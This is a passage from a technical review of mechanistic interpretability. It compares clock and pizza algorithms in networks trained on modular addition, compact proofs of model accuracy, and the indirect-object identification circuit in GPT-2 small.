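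The second test, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. For each embedding, there is one direction of change that raises the logit fastest, and gradient symmetricity is the average cosine of the angle between these two directions. A pizza network adds the embeddings together before doing anything else with them, so the same change to either one has the same effect and the cosine is 1. In the clock formula, the best direction for each embedding depends on the other input. With a single circle, the cosine is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. On a random sample of 100 combinations of inputs and candidate answers, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. By this measure, Model B is clearly not a pizza network, but it is also some way from an ideal clock.

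The third test, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. It divides the typical standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same difference by its standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal pizza algorithm, the correct logit depends only on the difference, so the value is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

The upper end of this scale is harder to interpret because an ideal clock gives the correct answer the same score for every pair, so both spreads are zero and the ratio is undefined. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes its departures from the clock formula, and means that they depend little on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that, with one circle isolated, Model B's correct logits vary with the sum a + b, which the formula does not predict. They suspect that the network adds the angles almost without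 noise and then reads out the answer imperfectly.

If the last two tests disagree, Zhong and colleagues classify a network as a pizza when its distance irrelevance is low, and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. This works if those are the only two candidates. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance in networks trained to add modulo 31 with a range of learning rules. Every value was above 0.97, far over the cut-off of 0.6, and they concluded that none of the networks was a pizza. But the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of their standard network. High distance irrelevance can therefore rule out the pizza's dependence on differences, but it doesn't establish that the clock formula describes what the network computes.

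In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both measures for many trained networks, using every combination of inputs and candidate answers instead of a sample of 100. Gradient symmetricity separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention better than distance irrelevance did, but the two groups overlapped on both measures. This overlap alone does not discredit the measures, because a network with ordinary attention can learn the pizza algorithm. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also argue that both groups use the same algorithm.

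### How attention and width affect the choice

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues defined an attention rate between 0 and 1 and replaced each head's attention with

rate × ordinary attention + (1 − rate) × constant attention.

A rate of 0 gives Model A and a rate of 1 gives Model B. They then trained many one-layer transformers at randomly chosen rates and kept those that answered every held-out question correctly. Among networks of width 128 (the number of entries in each embedding) with circular embeddings, low rates mostly led to pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a clear transition.

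In further runs, Zhong and colleagues also varied the width from 32 to 512. The wider the network, the higher the attention rate at which clocks took over, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, whereas an attention head assigns one number to each position at any width. Wide networks would then rely less on attention, and so less on the multiplication it makes possible. If this is right, a wide enough network should sometimes learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. They tried this at width 1,024 and got a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which is a pizza by both measures. This is better evidence that such networks exist than that they are common, because it took several attempts to get one.

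The transition still appeared when the neurons used a smoother nonlinear function, when the first and second inputs had separate embeddings, and when an equals sign followed the two numbers, as in the network for addition modulo 113.

Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these could be hybrids in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern in the logits appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

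What a network learns also depends on how the inputs enter it. Zhong and colleagues trained several simpler networks without attention. When the network added the two embeddings before its first layer, some runs produced pizzas, and an extra linear layer made pizzas more common. When it placed the embeddings side by side instead, so that each input had its own weights, distance irrelevance was generally very high and circular embeddings were less common. The networks of Sager and colleagues also keep the two inputs apart this way, which probably contributes to their high scores.

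### Networks that fit neither pattern

Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings, and the share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In the others, the principal components formed lines or three-dimensional loops resembling Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates at different rates in different directions. Zhong and colleagues did not determine what these networks compute.

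The test for circles is strict, so the two thirds of one-layer networks that fail it do not necessarily use an unknown algorithm. For each of the first four principal components, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of its variation a single wave accounts for, and they counted a network as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both score about 99.8%. But principal components need not line up with frequencies. If two circles are about equally large, one component can mix waves from both. A 1% admixture in each of the four components lowers the average to 99%, and the network fails the test even though its embedding consists entirely of circles.

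Some evidence suggests that this happens. Ding and colleagues compared principal components with a direct decomposition into frequencies and found that the components recovered the circles only loosely. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained transformers of the same design as Zhong and colleagues' and found that their neurons approximate waves of a single frequency, as expected if the embeddings consist of circles. Many of the networks that failed the test may therefore contain ordinary circles, which could work as clocks, pizzas or a mixture. The clean transition that Zhong and colleagues found at different attention rates and widths holds for the one-third of their one-layer networks that passed the test.

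## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

The clock and pizza algorithms differ only in their middle steps, where the clock multiplies coordinates and the pizza takes absolute values of a midpoint. Two overlapping groups of researchers (McCracken et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al.) argue that trained networks do not really differ even in those steps.

They dispute a wider conclusion that people drew from the work of Zhong and colleagues. According to the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Two unrelated algorithms for one small task would be a counterexample, and would suggest that a language model might contain many unrelated circuits for each thing it does.

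### What enters a neuron and what leaves it

A neuron's pre-activation is its weighted sum of the stream before it sets negative values to zero. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers, with ordinary attention, constant attention or none, and fitted waves to the pre-activations. In the first layer, nearly all of them are close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where the phases φ and φ′ determine the values of a and b at which the two waves peak. This is a first-degree expression, because it never multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had fitted their neurons with second-degree polynomials, which do contain such products.

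The two fits are compatible because they describe different quantities. Nanda and colleagues fitted a neuron's output, after the neuron has set negative values to zero, and that step creates products by itself. If a neuron has no bias (a constant added to its pre-activation) and receives exactly the first-degree expression above, a first-degree formula explains only about 74% of the variance in its output, whereas a second-degree polynomial explains at least 96%. Such a neuron would pass the 85% cut-off that Nanda and colleagues used, although its input contains no second-degree terms. Their fit therefore cannot show whether attention had already multiplied anything.

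McCracken and colleagues could fit every layer with first-degree waves and keep accuracy at 100% in networks without attention, but in transformers this worked only for the first layer. Later transformer layers also contained waves in a + b, the quantity that the clock algorithm computes.

### The Chinese Remainder Theorem, approximately

McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as carrying out one procedure that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 15 = 3 × 5. To add 11 and 9 modulo 15, we can work out the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. Modulo 3, the inputs are 2 and 0, so the answer leaves remainder 2 and must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Modulo 5, the inputs are 1 and 4, so the answer leaves remainder 0 and must be 0, 5 or 10. The answer is 5, the only number on both lists.

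Waves can directly group numbers by remainder. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so all numbers with the same remainder modulo 3 share a point on its circle. A wave of frequency 3 repeats every five numbers, so it groups them by remainder modulo 5.

The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so no two numbers share a point on the circle. But each number has neighbours, which change with the frequency. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours an approximate coset (a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder). Each frequency narrows the candidates to those near the right answer on its circle, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency. This restates the earlier explanation of why the clock network needs more than one frequency.

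They had first proposed a simpler hypothesis, that networks with a composite modulus would use the frequencies that divide it. Networks trained to add modulo 66 did favour those frequencies. But many networks learned only one of them, alongside frequencies that do not divide 66, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike.

How many frequencies does the procedure need? McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every rival by more than δm, provided that

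m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. Set ρ to ½ and δ to 0.1. Four frequencies are then enough for n = 113, six for n = 1,130 and eight for n = 11,300. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, by about two for every tenfold increase. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also followed a logarithmic curve closely, with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention, and for both prime and composite moduli.

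Some networks don't follow this pattern. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, about n/2. For example, the networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a learned embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) also reports networks without attention whose weights differ qualitatively in structure from the usual sine waves.

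The procedure is also general enough to cover both the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search method that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits could compute the same features very differently. Their proof about the number of frequencies even starts from the clock's formula for the logits. So the networks may well share an algorithm at this level, but they could still differ in how they compute the sum from the two inputs.

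### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim, that the networks do not differ there either. They take all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together and ask what information reaches them as a group. The answer depends on the phases. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

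The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. Every neuron receives only this midpoint, and over all input pairs the midpoints fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm.

If the phases for a and b are independent, the neurons receive four numbers instead of two: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These keep the positions of the two inputs separate. Two independent positions on circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two inputs flattens the torus into the disc.

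The clock's picture cannot arise under these conditions, because it requires cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) to be among the neurons' inputs, and no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces them. This follows almost directly from the first-degree form of the pre-activations, so the argument is no stronger than the measurements that support that form.

In practice, the change from disc to torus is gradual. Under the theorem, any mismatch between the phases gives a torus, but a mismatch of δ moves only a fraction sin²(δ/2) of the variance off the disc. This fraction is 1% when δ is about 11 degrees and 50% when δ is 90 degrees.

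Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this to a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the clock network's neurons of frequency 21, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations, and the points formed a disc that looked nearly identical to the pizza network's. These neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as distinctive of pizza networks. By contrast, in a network that places the two embeddings side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

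### The test on 703 networks of each design

The disc in the clock network comes from one frequency in one network, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59. Two designs were transformers, with ordinary or constant attention. The other two had no attention and either added the embeddings or placed them side by side. For every neuron, they recorded the centre of mass of its activity and the pair of inputs that activated it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, that pair lies on the line a = b.

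They then compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The last two columns below show the same distance for the older measures from Zhong and colleagues. Distances are comparable only within a column.

| Designs compared | Strongest activation | Centre of mass | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
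| Ordinary and constant attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.172 | 0.195 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.199 | 0.213 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 0.261 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

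(Elsewhere in the paper, the first two distances in the top row are 0.024 and 0.018.)

The two kinds of attention are much closer to each other than to either of the other designs when compared by where their neurons are active. The difference between them is still statistically significant, but with this many networks even a slight difference would be significant.

The result is less clear for gradient symmetricity. By that measure, networks with ordinary attention are almost as far from those with constant attention (0.78) as from networks that simply add the embeddings (0.97). The two attention groups overlap, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasise, but they differ on average.

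The training settings also limit the comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues chose their own settings, including a far smaller weight-decay coefficient than Zhong and colleagues used. The 703 networks therefore show what is typical under those settings, which may differ from what was typical in the original study.

### What ordinary attention adds

Ordinary attention accounts for part of the remaining difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it gives some first-layer neurons a second-degree term in addition to the usual first-degree waves. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to supply products to all the neurons. Their statement that the clock does not occur naturally in practice is a little too strong, because products do reach some neurons. The best fit for a typical first-layer neuron is still first-degree, however.

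A disc in the first layer is also compatible with the low gradient symmetricity that Zhong and colleagues measured in Model B. The disc describes pre-activations for the network's 59 learned embeddings. Gradient symmetricity measures the effect of small changes to those embeddings, and such changes also alter how attention divides between the two positions. Ordinary attention can therefore clearly affect the gradients while contributing little to the pre-activations on real inputs.

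Sager and colleagues seem to provide stronger evidence for the clock. In their networks, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the values expected of a pizza. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula raised the explained variance in the logits by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial pizza logits.

But these networks have no attention and keep the two inputs side by side, which is the design that gives a torus. A torus preserves both positions, so the outputs need not depend on the distance between a and b. The result is consistent with the account of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, but it has little bearing on whether transformers multiply in their attention heads. It does show that a network can produce outputs without the pizza's pattern without having attention heads to do the multiplying.

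### Internal activations and final logits

Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear which part of the network each side describes. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by a pattern in the logits, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and explicitly not by the circuit that computes it. Nanda and colleagues found their waves in a + b in the output of the MLP. The disc and the torus describe what enters the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues give a similar account in a conference abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that networks with either kind of attention have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

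He and colleagues worked out how pizza-like neurons can produce sharp outputs. Their network adds the embeddings, so its neurons can receive only midpoints. If a neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + two terms that depend on the neuron's phase].

In trained networks, the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the phase-dependent terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons. If all frequencies contribute equally, the total has a peak at a + b and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, gets the highest score, and 6 and 10 each rise half as far above the rest as 8 does. The false peaks come from the squared cosine, which is another form of the pizza's weakness. The answer is always right, but the clock formula explains only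 about two thirds of the variance in these logits.

There is also reason to expect similar final layers in networks that differ internally. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proves that if the output weights lie in a plane and line up with the features they read, the loss is lowest when the weights are evenly spaced around a circle. It also argues that the output weights settle into this arrangement before the embeddings do. A circular readout suits the task whatever happens earlier in the network, so finding one is weak evidence about the steps before it.

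One disagreement remains over where the multiplication happens. Zhong and colleagues located it in attention, but the disc in their own published clock network is evidence against this. Nanda and colleagues report that in the network for addition modulo 113, attention supplies products only at frequencies 35 and 52. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the MLP receives a plain sum of the two inputs' waves, which is a disc. The original clock network therefore seems to start like a pizza at three of its five frequencies.

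However, its outputs at those three frequencies differ from those of a simple pizza. Along the readout directions, a single wave in a + b explains 93 to 97% of the variance, compared with 81% for a pure pizza. In the network of Yip and colleagues, doubled frequencies accounted for a similar difference. They cannot account for it here, because none of the five key frequencies is twice another modulo 113. Biases in the neurons might, since they change how the output depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre. Neither the clock nor the pizza, as it stands, describes every step of this network at those frequencies.

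The question is also unsettled in the literature. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a study of modular multiplication, Nguyen (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues for showing that the same task has multiple solutions, then cites the work that unifies all known addition algorithms.

### What this means for an exact description

The dispute has not overturned the formula for the logits. But the formula would fit the network for addition modulo 113 just as well if attention did the multiplying, or if the neurons did it from a disc or a torus. An exact description of the logits can therefore leave open how the network computes them, so anyone who claims to have described a network exactly has to specify which numbers the description covers.

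Correct answers are even weaker evidence of whether two networks use the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues fitted the clock formula to the training pairs of two groups of networks, and in both groups it gave the right answer for every held-out pair. It explained 57% of the variance in the logits in one group and 42% in the other. The groups also differed in how widely the computation was spread over the 256 first-layer neurons. Standard training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 neurons, but when Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a training signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254. They count this as one algorithm in two circuits, though the spread-out networks are more robust to losing neurons and the concentrated ones learn subtraction about twice as fast.

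These differences matter to someone who wants to change the network or remove part of it, but not to someone who only wants to predict its answers. Suppose one fixed every head's attention at one half for each input in the network for addition modulo 113. If attention does the essential multiplying at frequencies 35 and 52, the waves in a + b at those frequencies should shrink sharply in the logits. If the neurons can do the multiplying from the midpoint alone, most of each wave should remain. The formula for the logits can't be used to predict which would happen.

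## Proving a network's accuracy from its explanation

A formula can explain 98% of the variance in a network's logits even if the network gets every question wrong. In the sum of the clock's five equally weighted waves modulo 113, for example, the right answer scores 5 and its strongest rival scores 2.59. A network whose logits matched this sum, except for an extra 2.5 points for the strongest rival on every question, would always pick that rival. The formula would still explain about 98% of the variance, because only one logit in 113 would be off.

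A proof can rule out such cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A program computes the bound from the network's weights, using the explanation to reduce the computation needed. The proof combines a general argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy with a record of running the program on the network. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the program's running time.

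A program can always guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%, which is valid but useless. At the other extreme, it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 inputs, so a computer can do this almost instantly. No explanation can give more certainty than that, so we judge an explanation by how much computation it saves and how far the guaranteed accuracy drops as a result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that saving computation conflicts with keeping the guarantee high.

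### What an incomplete explanation costs

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 small networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. On average the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

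Running a network on every input takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues proved that these networks must be right on any sequence if they are right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking only those related sequences takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that use the whole explanation take about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees 70.2%.

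The guarantee drops because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In effect, it replaces each unexplained part's output with the most damaging value, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. For example, the last number in the sequence also affects the logits through a shortcut around the head. A thorough proof would check every combination of largest and last number. A shorter one finds the most harmful shortcut contribution once and assumes that it always occurs.

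Small errors can also compound. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern approximates the product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

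In modular addition, the part of the proof that covers the MLP is the hardest to shorten. Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they checked those descriptions by running the network on every input. Yip et al. worked out how the neurons turn the MLP's inputs into its outputs in their pizza-type networks for addition modulo 59.

Take the neurons of one frequency k, with w = 2πk/59. Each has a phase φ, and its output is

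max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))

times the pizza's factor, which depends on a − b and is the same for all of them. (When the cosine inside that factor is negative, the other half of the neurons are active, with the same result.) The neuron's effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. The most active neurons are those with φ close to −w(a+b)/2, and with the phase doubled they raise the logit of c = a + b most. If the phases covered the whole circle continuously, the sum over neurons would be an integral with an exact value:

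∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. This is the wave that the readout needs.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral, as adding up rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The curve's value at the neuron's phase gives the height, and the size of the neuron's weights gives the width. The estimate is off because the curve bends within each rectangle and because the phases do not sit exactly where the widths would require. The output phases are also only approximately double the input phases, which adds further error.

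Yip and colleagues bound the first two errors together, using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width v centred on its phase, the error is at most v²/2. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the cases where the phase lies inside and outside its rectangle.) If n equal rectangles cover the circle, each has width 2π/n and the total error is at most 2π²/n, so doubling the number of neurons halves the bound. Yip and colleagues did not measure the effect of changing the number of neurons, since all their networks have 512.

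The error bound also depends on how evenly the phases are spaced. At frequency 12 the average gap between phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. Equal, centred rectangles would give an error bound of 0.17, but the actual weights give 0.59. Yip and colleagues then tightened the bounds using the fact that the curve repeats every half turn, and added the error from the output phases. The table gives the results as a share of the integral's average size.

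| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The proved error bounds are below 100%, the error from replacing the integral with zero, so they are not worthless. The time to compute them grows only with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. But the bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, because the proof adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle, whereas in the network overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently.

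They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. The actual errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of these frequencies. The median bound on the integral was then 0.40, compared with 0.85 for assuming the integral is zero.

These bounds do not yet guarantee any level of accuracy. They cover the part of each neuron's output that comes from an absolute value, but leave out the rest of the MLP's output and the skip connection around it. A proof of accuracy would have to bound all of these and show that the total error is smaller than the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The current bounds are probably too loose for that, since they allow errors of up to half a wave's typical size.

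### Random phases and very wide networks

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) considered a network whose weights they set by hand. Each neuron has a frequency and two independent random phases, one for each input, and its output phase is the sum of the two. They proved that for any given question, the probability of a right answer tends to one as the number of neurons grows without limit.

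The average contribution of a neuron to the score of c is

(4/(3π²)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's formula without the pizza's factor, because averaging over the independent phases of the torus described earlier removes the dependence on a − b.

The guarantee is useful only at enormous widths. For a modulus P and D neurons, the probability of a right answer is at least

1 − 2P·exp(−DΔ²/72), with Δ = (4/(3π²))(1 − cos(2π/P)).

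For P = 113, this is above zero only with about 9 billion neurons or more, whereas the networks that Wang, Yao and colleagues trained had 2,000. The requirement is so high because the proof allows for all neurons having the same frequency, in which case the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 times as much as the right one. If the neurons were divided equally among the five key frequencies of the network for addition modulo 113, the same argument would require only about 92,000 neurons, which is still 180 times the 512 that are enough in practice.

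Random phases are also an inefficient way to approximate an integral. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons. With 116 equally weighted neurons at random phases, the typical error in Yip and colleagues' integral would be about a quarter of the integral's average size. The trained network's error at frequency 12 was 5%, so its phases and weights are arranged much better than they would be by chance.

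### Two accounts of networks that compose permutations

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members and, for each member, an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects, which are the ways to rearrange them, also form a group. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. A network that learns this task has 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of permutations.

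*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks by generalising the clock algorithm. The network represents each permutation as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. It then scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the clock algorithm. In the paper's main network for permutations, this formula explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits that the formula describes lowered the loss by 70%.

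In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and type of network and concluded that the network uses cosets. Here, a coset is a set such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 3. Each neuron has one such set. If the answer belongs to the set, the contributions of the two inputs roughly cancel. Otherwise the neuron can become active, and it then favours permutations outside the set. With enough neurons, only one candidate is left.

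*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but do not fully explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify how strongly a neuron responds when its inputs don't cancel, or include the constants that the network adds to its logits.

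The missing structure is a small set of vectors. In the most common case, the set has five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix of any permutation only reorders them. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Changing the question only changes the roles of the pairs, so the correct answer scores higher than the next best by the same amount on all 14,400 questions. This also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

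Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network's lead is the same on every question, so the program measures it on just one. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones, and counts a question as correct only if the lead is larger than that distance. The resulting guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be low.

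They trained 100 networks and compared three ways to bound their accuracy.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 14,400 questions | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks lacked some of the pairs or departed from the expected structure in another way. Without those networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Yet all 100 networks fitted the descriptions of single neurons in both earlier accounts, so the attempt at a proof exposed differences that those descriptions did not capture.

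The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning an informal explanation into a program, and they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also say that they got no useful bound from earlier explanations alone, but they give figures only for the coset account. If an account doesn't explain the neurons' multiplication, a program based on it can shorten little of the calculation.

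Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks because 53 is prime, yet the tests gave similar results. For instance, reversing the sign of one input's embedding cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it above 99%. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing may be only weak evidence if other explanations predict the same result. The evidence for the circuit in the sentence task also comes mainly from interventions.

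### Obstacles to a proof for the sentence task

Nobody appears to have proved a comparable bound for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The method of Gross and colleagues requires a defined distribution of inputs and a formal rule for scoring the outputs. Modular addition meets these requirements, but the sentence task lacks a complete list of inputs and a formal definition of a right answer. A proof might be possible even for an infinite set of inputs, but only if someone defined that set.

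A narrower task could use only the 15 templates, with their fixed lists of names, places and objects, and count an answer as right if the correct name outscores the repeated one. Running the model on every such sentence would give its exact accuracy, but only for those templates. A shorter proof would have to assume the worst possible effect from everything outside the circuit, including 118 of the model's 144 heads, and from the MLPs, whose role the circuit does not explain.

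Accuracy is harder to prove for deeper networks because errors can grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, which describes several layers' activity with one shared set of features. The error bound for each layer includes the previous layer's error, multiplied by the most the layer can amplify it. If every layer could double an error, one from the first layer could be 2,048 times as large by the twelfth.

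The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* prove only that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This does not require a definition of the right answer, but the guarantee would still hold if the circuit and the network both chose the wrong name.

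## The circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues wrote. The logit difference between the two names averages 3.56, and the probability of the correct name averages 49%. Always choosing the first name, or always the second, would not produce this result, because the correct name comes first in some sentences and second in others, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

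Wang and colleagues propose a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. The 26 heads of their circuit fall into seven classes. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. The table shows what each class does in the Mary and John sentence.

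| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that this name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | same as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
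| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | varies | copies names when the name movers are ablated |

The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads, but the full paper lists 26. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads, but each head belongs to it only at the position in the third column, so the circuit is 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

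### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, and another called a key at each position up to and including that one. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and copies information called values from them. Earlier heads can influence a later head through its query, keys or values.

In the Mary and John sentence, the circuit starts at "went", where the previous token heads attend one position back and record in the residual stream that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", because its key now contains the record of "John" and so matches the query from the second "John".

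Induction heads usually help a model continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. Here the head would predict "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

The evidence of repetition is now at the second "John", but the model has to produce the answer after the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, the repeated name) move the evidence to that position. At "to", they attend to the second "John", copy what the earlier heads left there, and write it into the stream. This changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but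 they lower its logit.

This route covers steps 2 and 3 of the procedure. No class of heads is responsible for step 1, finding the names. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, partly explained this step by studying name mover 9.9. They isolated the few directions in the residual stream that determine where this head attends, and the strength of the signal along those directions cleanly separated names from other words. Heads in the first few layers add much of this signal, long before any name recurs.

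### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

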